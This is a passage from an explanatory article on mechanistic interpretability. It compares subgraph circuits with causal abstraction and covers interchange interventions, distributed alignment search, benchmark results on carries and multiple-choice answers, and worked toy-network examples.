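In practice, researchers can define π for the hidden neurons by running both models on the same input and labeling the network's activations with the value the high-level variable takes. If two inputs produce the same activations but need different labels, the alignment fails. Activations that no input produces get no label, so only interchange interventions, which take their values from real runs, have a clear translation.

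The puzzle has 81 inputs, since each of its four places can hold any of three shapes. That makes 6,561 combinations of a base and one source, and 531,441 combinations of a base and two sources, with one source for each intermediate variable. The handmade network meets the condition on all of them.

An alignment can also be seen as a way to simplify the network in three steps. The first step deletes the leftover neurons and connects whatever came before them directly to whatever came after. The second merges each cell of the partition into a single variable, and the third merges the values of that variable that mean the same thing. The partition matters because two models can respond identically to matching interventions without any clear link between particular neurons and particular concepts. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement alone does not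 show where the network represents each high-level variable, and that a constructive abstraction adds this information.

### Taking away the carry

Mueller and colleagues apply the idea to language models in their benchmark, MIB. For two-digit addition they propose the school method. Call the digits of the first number X₁₀ and X₁ and those of the second Y₁₀ and Y₁. Then

C = 1 if X₁ + Y₁ is at least 10, and 0 otherwise
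leading digits = X₁₀ + Y₁₀ + C
last digit = the last digit of X₁ + Y₁

For 17 + 25, the ones add up to 12, so C is 1, the leading digit is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, and the last digit is 2. The test goes as follows:

1. Run the procedure on the source, 30 + 47. The ones add up to 7, so C is 0.
2. Run the procedure on the base, 17 + 25, but fix C at 0. The leading digit is now 1 + 2 + 0 = 3 and the last digit is still 2, so the procedure predicts 32.
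3. Run the language model on 30 + 47 and save the activations that supposedly represent the carry.
4. Run the language model on 17 + 25, overwrite those activations with the saved ones, and see whether it answers 32.

If the model still outputs 42, the patch changed nothing that matters for this sum. If it outputs 77, the patch transferred the whole answer from the source. An output of 32 is more informative because it is wrong for both sums and the school method predicts it.

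A single match could still be luck, so researchers repeat the test on many pairs and report the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA):

IIA = (interventions after which both models give the same output) / (interventions tried)

If the base and the source are always the same input, the patch changes nothing, and the IIA is just how often the network's output matches the procedure's. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) explains that a perfect score for every variable means all possible interventions have the same effect in the network and the procedure, although several rival algorithms can fit the same small network. Researchers can usually test only a sample of the possible interventions, so a measured score of 100% does not guarantee that the untested ones also match. IIA also compares only the outputs, whereas the condition for constructive abstraction covers every high-level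 variable.

### Distributed alignment search

The test requires knowing which activations to overwrite. Earlier researchers tested groups of neurons by brute force, which is slow and cannot find a carry stored as the difference between two neurons' activations. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns the right combination of neurons from examples.

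DAS works on one activation vector h, such as the residual stream at a certain layer and token position. It multiplies h by an orthogonal matrix Qᵀ, which rotates the coordinate axes and loses no information. The first k of the new coordinates stand for the high-level variable. For a base and a source input, the intervention is:

1. Compute the rotated vectors z(base) = Qᵀh(base) and z(source) = Qᵀh(source).
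2. Replace the first k coordinates of z(base) with those of z(source), and call the result z′.
3. Rotate back to get h′ = Qz′, put h′ in place of h(base), and let the network finish its run.

For the two neurons above, a 45-degree rotation gives one coordinate proportional to c and another proportional to s. With k = 1, swapping the first coordinate changes the carry and leaves s unchanged.

At first Q is random, so the swap has no particular meaning. DAS then adjusts Q by gradient descent to minimise

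loss = − average of log P(the output of H after the matching intervention),

where P is the probability that the patched network assigns to that output. For 17 + 25 with the carry from 30 + 47, the loss falls as the network gives a higher probability to 32. During training the network's weights stay fixed, and so do the procedure, the layer, the token position and k. A researcher who doesn't know the right layer or the right k has to run the search several times. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) removes part of this work with Boundless DAS, which learns the number of coordinates along with the rotation.

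The other coordinates can represent other variables in the procedure, and some represent none of them. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes an extra subspace for activity that has no effect on the behaviour. An alignment can therefore succeed without explaining everything in the vector.

The original experiments found perfect alignments for two relations, equality between two things and entailment between two words. A variable for "the first word entails the second" predicted the effect of every intervention, but the researchers could break its representation down further, into representations of the individual words. The representation of equality did not break down in this way. So even a perfect score does not mean that the high-level variable is the most detailed correct description of what the network stores.

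### Results for addition and multiple choice

Mueller and colleagues used DAS to look for the carry in two language models, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. They searched every layer at two token positions, the end of the second number and the end of the prompt, and used only sums that the models answered correctly.

They also looked for two variables in multiple-choice questions. A typical prompt says that a box is brown, asks what colour it is, and lists four options labelled A to D, with brown as option D. The proposed procedure first finds the position of the right option, here the fourth, and then retrieves the letter at that position. Suppose this is the base prompt, and that in the source prompt the right option comes second and has the letter Q. Swapping in the source prompt's position should make the model choose B, the second letter in the base prompt, while swapping in its answer letter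 should make the model choose Q.

The table gives the IIA in per cent, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets. "Whole vector" means the researchers swapped the entire activation vector without looking for a subspace. They used the same procedure for the science questions, which come from ARC, a set of school-level multiple-choice questions.

| Variable | Gemma-2, DAS | Gemma-2, whole vector | Llama-3.1, DAS | Llama-3.1, whole vector |
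|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry in addition | 31 (37) | 30 (36) | 52 (66) | 35 (46) |
| Position, colour questions | 79 (96) | 43 (69) | 78 (93) | 49 (69) |
| Letter, colour questions | 95 (100) | 62 (100) | 90 (99) | 74 (100) |
| Position, science questions | 76 (88) | 43 (74) | 74 (84) | 47 (72) |
| Letter, science questions | 88 (94) | 63 (100) | 88 (99) | 68 (100) |

The evidence is strongest for the position variable. The subspaces that DAS found reached between 84% and 96%, while swapping the whole vector reached at most 74%. The perfect scores for the answer letter are weaker evidence, because swapping the whole vector achieves them too, and every model that answers the question has to represent the letter at some point before outputting it.

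The carry scores are even weaker than they look. Half of the test pairs were random, and in about half of those the carry should have no effect on the answer. The other half were constructed pairs such as 17 + 75 and 11 + 71, which differ in the carry but have the same tens digits. A patch that did nothing would match the procedure on about half of the random pairs and none of the constructed ones, and so score about 25%. A patch that transferred the whole answer would get nearly all the random pairs wrong. But it would get 17 + 75 right, because removing the carry gives 82, which is also the sum of 11 and 71. If all the constructed pairs work this way, transferring the whole answer would score about 50% without isolating a carry.

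No method in the benchmark exceeded 46% on Gemma-2, and Mueller and colleagues describe the results for that model as at chance. They see only faint signs of success in Llama-3.1. Llama-3.1 answered 95% of the addition questions correctly, so an inability to add doesn't explain its weak results. The models may have no carry variable and add in some other way, or they may represent the carry in a form that no rotation can isolate. Their results may differ because Llama-3.1 treats a multi-digit number as one token, while Gemma-2 reads it digit by digit. A low score is evidence against the alignments that the researchers tried, but it doesn't rule out a carry elsewhere in the network.

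### Alignments that fit any algorithm

The definition of abstraction allows alignments more general than rotations, which might find the carry if it has a non-linear form. But *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that the test becomes trivial if the alignment can be any reversible function of each layer's activations. Any algorithm for a task then passes the interchange intervention test as an abstraction of any network that solves the task.

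The proof has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
- In every layer, there are some activations that would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

These conditions are fairly mild for a language model. Sutter and colleagues show that the second almost certainly holds for transformers with random weights, if we ignore rounding. The third can fail in theory but seems to hold in practice.

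Roughly, because the activations identify the input, an unrestricted function can compute from them the value each of the algorithm's variables would have. For every possible output, there are also activations that produce it, so the function can map the patched state back to activations that produce whatever the algorithm predicts. The alignment then performs the algorithm's computation, and the network only has to preserve the input and produce an output from the final activations.

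Sutter and colleagues also trained such functions, because a proof that one exists doesn't show that anyone could find it. They replaced the rotation in DAS with a reversible neural network. On a version of the matching-pairs puzzle, rotations scored much lower in a trained network's third layer than in earlier layers, which would normally suggest that the variables are easier to find in the earlier layers. This difference vanished with the more flexible alignments, which scored more than 80% even on a network with random weights.

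For IOI, the proposed algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded whether the giver's name came first or second in the sentence. Sutter and colleagues tested it on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the models with at least 160 million parameters had learned the task, but the flexible alignments fitted the algorithm to models of every size. They also reached 100% IIA on untrained models with random weights, which cannot do IOI. The score in those cases cannot be evidence that the model implements the algorithm.

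In practice, these alignments did not fit every algorithm. One algorithm for the puzzle, which copies the first input into its intermediate variable, stayed at about 50% with every type of alignment Sutter and colleagues used. They suspect that their reversible network was too small to extract the copied input.

Defenders of causal abstraction reply by restricting which alignments are allowed. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) treats the problem as one of which operations on a network may count as evidence for an abstraction. Linear alignments have some empirical support, because as of August 2025 nobody had found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model. But small recurrent networks do have such variables, and Geiger and colleagues think linearity is too restrictive an assumption to build into the theory. They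 would treat each way of dividing up a network as a hypothesis to test.

In the experiments with Pythia, linear alignments followed the model's real abilities more closely than more flexible ones did. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn IOI at around training step 3,000. The most flexible alignment scored nearly 100% from the start, while the linear one came close to that only at the end of training. However, linear alignments sometimes scored above the model's own accuracy, so they may learn part of the task themselves. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear alignments where there is reason to expect linear representations, but admit they cannot formally justify this preference.

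Restricting the alignments seems a reasonable reply, but it narrows the claim. A researcher who succeeds with DAS has shown that the algorithm describes the network, assuming the network stores its variables in linear subspaces. The claim would be more convincing if the same search failed on an untrained network and if the alignment worked on new material. For example, an alignment that matches a real variable for the giver's place in the sentence should work for any names. When Sutter and colleagues trained a flexible alignment on IOI sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with other names, it scored low.

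### Dormant directions and parasite features

Rotations can be misleading too. In 2023 Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues argued that patching a subspace can change a network's output through a normally dormant pathway. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) discusses and extends this argument.

The problem requires two directions in the activation vector. The first, d, reflects some property of the input, but later layers ignore it. The second, m, is zero on all ordinary inputs, but would change the output if it were nonzero. Swapping d between two runs therefore has no effect, and neither does swapping m, since it is zero in both runs. Geiger and colleagues consider the null result for m an advantage of interchange interventions, because it keeps researchers from mistaking a direction that can control the network for one that the network uses.

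But DAS can choose a direction halfway between d and m. Suppose d is −1 in the base run and 1 in the source run, and m is 0 in both. The position along this diagonal is (d + m)/√2, or about −0.71 in the base run and 0.71 in the source run. The patch moves the base run to the source's position by adding 1 to both d and m. Now d is 0 and m is 1, so the dormant direction m is active and the output changes. The patched subspace seems to represent the property and control the output, but in an ordinary run the network never passes information from one direction to the other. The DAS training objective rewards the right output, so it doesn't penalize this solution.

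Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues argued in a 2024 reply that there is nothing inherently wrong with an intervention that uses directions the network ignores. Geiger was an author of both papers. The argument is plausible for directions like d, since a variable that many neurons encode together may well overlap with directions that have no effect, and the definition of abstraction only requires that the interventions have the right results. But the reply does not show that the network uses the pathway when nobody intervenes, and most people who ask how a model performs a task want to know what it does in ordinary runs.

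The newer argument doesn't depend on a dormant direction. Most English-speaking models choose between "is" and "are" by tracking whether the subject is singular or plural, and don't use its gender. Suppose we add a neuron to such a model that records the subject's gender but has no connections to anything later. The model behaves exactly as before. Yet an alignment can combine the new neuron with the direction that controls the verb, so that swapping in a female subject makes a verb plural. The model then appears to have a gender variable that determines whether the verb is singular or plural. Sutter and colleagues call this a parasite feature. Checking for dormant directions would not expose the problem, because the direction that controls the verb is active in ordinary use.

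This example should fail a thorough test. If the base and the source are both "The woman next to the counter", the patch changes nothing and the model continues with "is", but the false procedure predicts "are". The case that Makelov and colleagues worried about is harder to detect this way, because the ignored direction can track a property that determines the right answer.

This problem also occurs in real models without an artificial neuron, because they often have directions that separate inputs by a property the model doesn't use for the task. Sutter and colleagues report that DAS found parasite features in pretrained models when it used linear alignments slightly more flexible than rotations. They conclude that matching an algorithm under intervention is necessary for a faithful explanation, but not sufficient. One of their two tasks was two-digit addition, where even a high IIA for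 the carry would not establish whether the model carries a one when it adds 17 and 25 without intervention.

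## Why being part of a network differs from being an abstraction of it

Subgraph circuits and causal abstractions might be the same thing at different levels of detail. If so, a circuit would relate to its network in only one way. A list of 26 attention heads and a procedure for discarding the repeated name would both describe what GPT-2 small does with an IOI sentence, but the procedure would leave out more detail.

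Some definitions make this reading easy. Barez and colleagues use "mechanism" for the organisation of activations, features or transformations that produces a behaviour, and present the circuit, a subgraph, as a common way to describe a mechanism. The subgraph is then both a part of the network and a description of it. Sun and Toneva distinguish circuits from interpretations, but they formally define a circuit as a causal model that gives the network's output on every input in the task. The model's variables don't have to be components of the network, and a model that computes the whole answer in one step, with a single hidden variable, always meets the definition.

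Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, on the other hand, separates the two, with one track for locating circuits and another for locating causal variables. In Arad and colleagues' competition on this benchmark, entrants in the circuit track submitted subgraphs or importance scores for components, while entrants in the other track submitted a location in the network and a function that re-expresses the activations there. The tracks may be separate only for convenience. The philosophy of science, where the same question arose about brains, offers a better reason to think there are two relations.

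### Levels of parts and levels of description

Much of the confusion comes from the word "level". An attention head is at a lower level than the network that contains it, and a network's activations are at a lower level than the algorithm the network runs. The philosopher Carl Craver, in *Levels* (2015), argues that such uses of the word have little in common. He distinguishes them by the kinds of item being ranked and by what makes one item higher than another.

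Craver's levels of mechanisms relate the activity of a whole to the activities of its parts. When a rat learns its way through a maze, its hippocampus forms a map of the maze. Within the hippocampus, connections between cells grow stronger, and at those connections, receptor molecules open. Each activity takes place inside the previous one and contributes to it. A part counts as a component only if it is relevant to some activity of the whole. A pool player's arm muscles and hair are both parts of the player, but only the muscles contribute to the winning shot. Listing a system's components therefore requires first choosing an activity to explain.

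Subgraph circuits fit this account well. Wang and colleagues selected their 26 heads for their contribution to IOI, and a different task would require a different selection.

Marr (1982) instead describes a single system at three levels of analysis, a framework popular in cognitive science. One of his examples is a supermarket cash register. At the most abstract level, the register does addition, and a theory of addition explains why this is the right operation. For instance, the bill shouldn't depend on the order in which a customer presents the goods. The next level describes the method, which is to represent prices in Arabic numerals and add them with carrying, as taught in school. The lowest level is the hardware. A child with a pencil may follow the same algorithm as the register, so Marr describes the levels as only loosely coupled.

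The carrying algorithm is what the register's calculating machinery as a whole does, described without mentioning wires. It is not a part of the register in the way that the cash drawer is, and the lower levels on this list are not smaller than the higher ones. Craver therefore classes Marr's levels as levels of realisation, which describe the same system in different terms. He notes that the algorithm is neither located inside the computation nor a stage of it.

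Causal abstraction is the kind of relation Marr described, with an exact condition for when the coarser description is correct. This is consistent with evidence that descriptions and parts can vary independently. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that one abstract algorithm covers the seemingly different circuits researchers had found in networks trained on modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock. Hu and colleagues cite similar findings in which the algorithm stayed fairly consistent across training and model scale while the components carrying it out changed. Even a coarse list of heads would become inaccurate if those heads were replaced by others.

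*Levels of Organization* argues that even Craver's modest notion of a level is problematic, and that scale and composition can replace it. But this objection still accepts composition, which is all that the contrast with realisation requires. Craver, Tabery and Illari (2024), in *Notes to Mechanisms in Science*, themselves warn of a "considerable danger of equivocation" between levels of mechanisms and other kinds of levels.

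### A network small enough to check by hand

Consider a network with three inputs, a, b and c, each of which is 0 or 1. It has two hidden units and one output:

h1 = ab + c
h2 = ab − c
y = (h1 + h2)/2

The c terms cancel, so y = ab, which is 1 if a and b are both 1, and 0 otherwise. An obvious high-level model has one intermediate variable V, meaning "a and b", and an output equal to V.

The network's graph has eight edges. Each input has an edge to each hidden unit, and each hidden unit has an edge to the output. To find a subgraph circuit, start with the input a = 1, b = 1, c = 0, and corrupt c by changing it to 1. The result depends on which of c's two edges carry the corrupted value:

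| Corrupted edges from c | h1 | h2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| To h1 only | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| To h2 only | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Both | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Corrupting either edge alone moves the output by 0.5, so a method that tests one edge at a time, such as ACDC, would keep both unless its threshold were higher than 0.5. But both could be removed, because corrupting them together doesn't change the output. Raising the threshold wouldn't solve this, because changing a to 0 on its edge to h1 also moves the output by 0.5, and the network's output does depend on a.

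In this example, testing the edges separately keeps two edges when the network needs neither. In the earlier example, it discarded two redundant edges even though the network needed one of them. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (Tan et al., 2026) gives this kind of dependence between pathways as a reason to train graph neural networks to find circuits.

Optimising the edges together would also solve the problem in this case. Give the edges from c to h1 and h2 the masks m1 and m2, and write c′ for the corrupted value. The output is then

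y = ab + (m2 − m1)(c′ − c)/2,

so lowering both masks equally costs nothing. The search can then drop both edges and return the other six.

Any subgraph that computes y on all eight inputs must include both hidden units. If we fix h2 at any constant, changing ab from 0 to 1 raises the output by only 0.5, when it should rise by 1. The same happens if we fix h1. So even a perfect search returns a circuit with two hidden units, while the high-level model has one intermediate variable.

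### Looking for the variable

An interchange intervention can test whether one of the hidden units is V. The base input is still (1, 1, 0), and the source is (0, 1, 1). V is 1 in the base and 0 in the source, so the high-level model predicts that patching V will change the output to 0.

The hidden units are h1 = 1 and h2 = 1 in the base, and h1 = 1 and h2 = −1 in the source. Patching h1 replaces a 1 with a 1, so the output stays at 1 and the prediction fails. Patching h2 gives the predicted 0 here, but not for every source. With (0, 1, 0) as the source, V is still 0, but patching h2 gives 0.5, a value that the high-level model never outputs.

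Suppose we now patch the direction (h1 + h2)/2 and leave (h1 − h2)/2 unchanged. For the original pair of inputs, the source value of the first and the base value of the second are both 0. Both hidden units therefore become 0, and so does the output, as predicted. This works for every pair of inputs, because (h1 + h2)/2 always equals ab and the output depends on nothing else. Like the carry in the earlier two-neuron example, V is therefore a combination of two nodes' values, not a node or an edge of the graph.

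Patching both hidden units completely would pass the same test, but V is not the whole pair, because the pair also carries c, as (h1 − h2)/2. If the network had a second output that used c, patching the pair could change that output too, while patching only the direction for V would not. If the high-level model also had a variable for c, the two variables could not be assigned to separate groups of hidden units, because each variable depends on both units.

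Real training can produce the same difficulty. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, by Atticus Geiger, Jacqueline Harding and Thomas Icard, discusses a network trained on the matching-pairs puzzle. Researchers could not align the algorithm's variables with sets of hidden units, but they succeeded after rotating the activations.

Pruning a network before interpreting it can hide this. If the corrupted value of c is 0, both hidden units equal ab whenever the six-edge circuit runs, so each looks like a unit for "a and b". But in the full network, h1 equals ab on only half of the inputs.

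### What the two relations allow

A subgraph circuit consists of some of a network's own parts, while a causal abstraction relates the network to a separate model. The six edges in the subgraph belong to this network, but the high-level model for "a and b" could also describe many other networks, or a light with two switches in series.

This affects what a researcher can delete. To run the subgraph, we ablate the two edges from c and see whether the output is still right. We can't isolate V by ablating the other nodes, because V isn't a separate node from h1 and h2, and ablating them removes V too. We could run the high-level model on paper, but that would only show its predictions, not whether the network's behavior matches them.

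A subgraph that includes every edge passes its test trivially, so *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) places useful circuits somewhere between the full network and the empty subgraph. An abstraction, however, can cover the whole network and still be informative. For example, a model with one variable for "a and b" and another for c accounts for all the activity in our hidden layer, and we still learn something from it that we don't learn from the list of units. Abstractions can also be trivial, as when the network is treated as its own high-level model, but for reasons other than covering every unit.

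Finally, an abstraction assigns meanings to values. In the toy network, h1 is 1 on both (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1), although "a and b" is true of only the first. The subgraph can include h1 without specifying what a value of 1 means, but an alignment for V has to translate each state of the hidden layer into true or false.

Once values have meanings, they can be wrong. Geiger, Harding and Icard adopt three conditions for an internal state to represent a property: the state carries information about the property, the system uses that information, and the state can misrepresent the property. The direction for V meets all three. When we set its value to 0 while a and b are both 1, the network computes its answer as if "a and b" were false, and the answer is wrong. A node can meet these conditions too, but someone first has to propose what it represents, and placing it in a subgraph doesn't do that.

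Descriptions can also contradict each other, whereas two different subgraphs may both be sufficient if the network has redundant routes. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes a case in which two groups gave apparently valid explanations of the same model but proposed inconsistent mechanisms. At least one of those explanations must be wrong somewhere, even if both groups identified parts that matter.

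### The case for needing both

Many philosophers would accept these distinctions but object to having to choose between them. In their accounts, a mechanism is a set of parts and the organisation that lets them produce something. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to neural networks in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*. They doubt that a network has one true decomposition, and would choose among the options by how well each supports a purpose, such as controlling outputs or detecting deception. They see causal abstraction as a formal version of the idea that different levels of description can serve different goals.

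Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, explicitly ask for both a subgraph and an algorithm. They want a mechanistic explanation to identify the relevant components, how they are organised and how they interact, with no gaps in the causal chain. They also want it to describe Marr's algorithmic and computational levels in enough detail that someone could turn it into a working program. An explanation that only gives the right outputs is behaviourally faithful, but to be "explanatorily faithful", its intermediate values must also match the network's activations at each layer. A subgraph alone fails this standard because it doesn't provide an algorithm, as does an algorithm that doesn't say where in the network its steps occur. However, comparing V with h1 and h2 requires an alignment, so the standard relies on the kind of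 translation that causal abstraction makes explicit.

The toy network supports their demand. A good explanation would include the facts that both hidden units compute "a and b", that c enters them with opposite signs, and that averaging the units cancels c. Neither the six-edge circuit nor the high-level model with V alone includes this cancellation, because the circuit drops c's edges and the model has no c. Hu and colleagues draw a useful distinction between showing that a component matters, finding out what it does, and working out how the components' roles depend on one another. Ablating h1 shows only that it matters.

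The two relations remain distinct even when an explanation needs both. Philosophers' examples can obscure this distinction. Williams and colleagues illustrate levels by explaining a neuron's firing through a lower-level mechanism, the opening and closing of ion channels. This is an example of composition, whereas the causal abstraction framework they cite concerns descriptions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi likewise write of "levels of abstraction" when they mean features that make up larger circuits. In an experiment, confusing the two relations could lead someone to conclude that h1 represents "a and b" because the network needs h1 to compute it.

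In practice, being part of a network can be hard to distinguish from being an abstraction of it. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) argues that neural networks blur Marr's distinction between algorithm and implementation, so explanations may mix the two. Sometimes a single unit satisfies both relations. If our network had a single hidden unit equal to ab, that unit would be a component of the circuit and would also represent V. The curve detectors that Olah and colleagues studied come close to satisfying both relations.

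Geiger, Harding and Icard give a more ambitious reason for keeping the two together. They argue that the algorithm can help determine what the parts are. We can read the direction for V from the output weights of our toy network, but in a large network researchers often find such directions by training an alignment to a proposed algorithm, as in DAS. If they had to choose the parts before proposing an algorithm, they might never consider those directions.

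They also discuss a case that shows the limits of this approach. A system for the matching-pairs puzzle checks the first pair and computes the final answer from all four shapes in one step. Unlike the usual algorithm, it never checks the second pair separately. The second pair matches exactly when the system's two computed values agree, so we can still translate its states into those of the usual algorithm. But to imitate a change to that algorithm's variable for the first pair, we would have to overwrite one value in the system and also replace the function that computes the final answer.

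Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that this system implements the usual algorithm in a minimal sense, but acknowledge that many people would deny that it really solves the puzzle that way. They think the translation explains the system well only if it helps predict what the system will do in new cases, which is more likely if the variables correspond to something native to the system. Showing that they do requires evidence about how the system works, beyond the existence of a translation.

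## Whether one reading can be translated into the other

A claim about a subgraph might translate into a claim about a high-level model, even though the subgraph is part of the network and the model is an abstraction of it. If researchers could translate every such claim, they would need only one vocabulary. Geiger and colleagues come close to proposing this, since they treat subgraph analysis as a special case of causal abstraction. Other researchers define an explanation as a subgraph plus an interpretation of it. Some texts go further and call the subgraph itself an abstraction.

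### Subgraph analysis as a special case of abstraction

For any subgraph circuit, Geiger and colleagues build a high-level model with just three variables:

- X is the network's input.
- Z is a switch. It is 0 if the network is intact, and 1 if a researcher has cut every connection outside the subgraph.
- Y is the network's output.

The mechanism for Y is

Y = the full network's output on X, if Z = 0
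Y = B(X), if Z = 1,

where B is the behaviour that the subgraph is supposed to preserve, written as a function from inputs to outputs. If Z is 1 and the input is outside the task, Y takes a special "undefined" value.

The alignment takes X and Y directly from the network. Z is 0 if every node that has lost an incoming edge has the value it would have in an ordinary run on the same input, and 1 otherwise. (The paper's sentence introducing this map has Y set to 0, but the formula sets Z, which is clearly what the construction requires.) Cutting the outside connections in the network translates into setting Z to 1 in the high-level model.

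The abstraction condition now has only two cases. If we choose an input and cut nothing, both models give the full network's output, so they agree. If we choose an input from the task and cut the connections outside the subgraph, the network gives the subgraph's output and the high-level model gives B(X). The high-level model is therefore an abstraction of the network exactly when the subgraph preserves the behaviour.

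The toy network from the previous section illustrates this. Its equations were

h1 = ab + c
h2 = ab − c
y = (h1 + h2)/2,

and its six-edge circuit left out both edges from c. Let B be ab, and ablate c by replacing it with its average, 0.5. On the input (1, 1, 1), the hidden units change from 2 and 0 to 1.5 and 0.5. Their values are now abnormal, so Z is 1, and the output is still 1, as B requires. If we cut only the edge from c to h1, the hidden units are 1.5 and 0 and the output is 0.75. The seven-edge subgraph fails to preserve the behaviour, and the abstraction fails with it.

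The condition can technically fail even when the circuit works. If the replacement value for c is 0, cutting the edges changes nothing on inputs where c is already 0. The alignment then assigns Z the value 0, while Z is 1 in the high-level model. Comparing only the outputs would fix this.

Real circuits rarely match the network exactly, so Geiger and colleagues also define approximate abstraction. The researcher chooses a measure of how much two results differ, a probability distribution over interventions, and a statistic such as the average. With suitable choices, approximate abstraction becomes the tolerance test used earlier to define a subgraph circuit.

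So the translation works, but it reveals little about what the circuit computes. In the three-variable model, the only variable between input and output records whether a researcher has cut the network. No variable stands for "a and b", so the model can't predict the effect of changing that quantity while leaving the input alone. Another network might add a and b, subtract 1 and replace any negative result with 0. It would get the same answers by a different method, and a circuit that preserved those answers would have the same three-variable model.

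The model doesn't identify the subgraph either. If a network has two redundant routes, each is a different subgraph circuit, but both have the same X, Y, Z and B. They differ only in the alignment, which specifies the connections the researcher cuts when Z changes to 1.

Geiger and colleagues acknowledge the first limitation when they discuss concept erasure, in which researchers remove information about a concept from a network's activations and check whether the network loses a related ability. For example, a captioning model without the concept "dog" should describe pictures of dogs badly. Geiger and colleagues represent this experiment with the same three variables, where Z records whether the researcher has erased the concept. They point out that the high-level model has no variable for the concept itself, and that ablation studies investigate whether a network uses a concept, not how.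 Subgraph analysis has the same limitation.

The treatment of causal mediation is somewhat more informative. If a group of neurons carries the whole effect of changing one input to another, a chain from X to Z to Y describes the network, with no direct arrow from X to Y. Z is the neurons' activation vector instead of a switch, so the chain shows that the effect passes through them. But the values of Z are raw activations, and the researcher still has to work out what they mean.

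### Path patching as a recursive interchange intervention

The framework also covers path patching, which measures how one component influences another along a particular connection. An ordinary interchange intervention takes its values from a normal run on a source input, while a recursive interchange intervention can take them from a run that already contains an intervention.

Consider a network whose input x is 0 or 1. It has a sender S, a receiver R and a side node F:

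S = x
F = 2S
R = S + F
y = R + F

On the base input x = 1, S is 1, F is 2, R is 3 and y is 5. To isolate the direct connection from S to R, using x = 0 as the source:

1. Run the base input with S set to its source value, 0, and F frozen at its base value, 2. R is now 2. Record this value.
2. Run the base input again with R fixed at 2 and nothing else changed. F is 2, so y is 4.

The output has fallen by 1. An ordinary interchange intervention on S would have reduced it from 5 to 0, because S also acts through F. Simpler versions of path patching freeze nothing, so R would be 0 in the first step and y would be 2 in the second. That fall of 3 measures everything S contributes through R.

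The nested run is necessary because R is 3 when x is 1 and 0 when x is 0, so no input gives it the value 2. This makes a high-level reading harder, since an alignment built from ordinary runs has no label for an R of 2. A researcher could perform the same nested intervention in a high-level model with counterparts for S, F and R and compare the outputs. But path patching doesn't require such a model. Without one, it shows how much influence travels along a connection, but not what information the connection carries.

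### A subgraph plus an interpretation

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Maxime Méloux and colleagues include both readings in their definition of an explanation, which is a pair (S, τ). S is a subgraph with at least one path from the network's inputs to its outputs. For each variable in a proposed algorithm, τ contains a map that translates the activations of a group of neurons into a value of that variable.

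One of their examples is a network that recognises rectangles. Some modules detect edges, others detect right angles, and a final component checks for four right angles. S would include these parts and their connections, while τ would specify which activations indicate a right angle.

The maps should also be consistent. If we run one step of the network and translate the result, we should get the same value as if we translate first and then run the corresponding step of the algorithm. In the toy network, S could be the six-edge circuit, and τ could read "a and b" from the average of h1 and h2. Reading "a or b" from the same average would be inconsistent, because the average is 0 when only a is 1. Both readings use the same subgraph, so under this definition the error is in τ.

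A researcher who uses this definition still has to decide whether to check the maps in the circuit alone or in the intact network. As the previous section showed, h1 can look like a unit for "a and b" inside the circuit but not in the intact network. The pair is therefore a claim about the network only if τ also passes the check when nothing is ablated.

Sun and Toneva call the subgraph a circuit and the algorithm an interpretation. They define an interpretation as a causal model that abstracts a circuit and whose outputs stay within a chosen error of the circuit's throughout the task. Every circuit is trivially an interpretation of itself. They also define a "representation", which abstracts the circuit into a single chain of layers in which the activations and the output are each close to a linear function of the other.

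In these definitions the abstraction relation connects the interpretation to the circuit, so we also need to know what connects the circuit to the network. As the previous section noted, their formal definition of a circuit requires only that it give the network's outputs, not that it consist of the network's parts. That allows some strange results. Consider this program:

N = a + b
output = 1 if N = 2, and 0 otherwise

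The program agrees with the toy network on all eight inputs, so it meets the definition of a circuit. "Count the ones, then check whether there are two" is a perfect abstraction of the program, so it qualifies as an interpretation. But the network doesn't count the ones, since its hidden units have the same values on (0, 0, 0), which has no ones, and (1, 0, 0), which has one.

Sun and Toneva's experiments on pretrained models use circuits made of the models' own components, so this gap is more in their definition than in their practice. Requiring the circuit to be a subgraph, as their informal description does, could close it.

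### Treating the subgraph itself as an abstraction

In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi use causal abstraction to define circuits. They write in a figure caption that the circuit in a circuit explanation "is a constructive abstraction" of the network's computational graph. The figure's example is the IOI subgraph recovered by ACDC, highlighted within the graph of GPT-2 small. They also judge circuits by removing the same components from both the circuit and the network, which makes sense only if the circuit's components belong to the network.

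The obvious way to align a subgraph with the network that contains it is to match each node in the subgraph with the same node in the network and ignore everything else. Under this alignment, the subgraph can be a constructive abstraction of the network if the omitted parts have no effect on the remaining nodes. The alignment fails for the toy network because, on the input (1, 1, 1), h1 is 1 in the six-edge circuit with c ablated to 0, but 2 in the intact network.

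Relabelling the values of h1 doesn't help:

| Input | h1 in the intact network | h1 in the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1, 1) | 1 | 0 |

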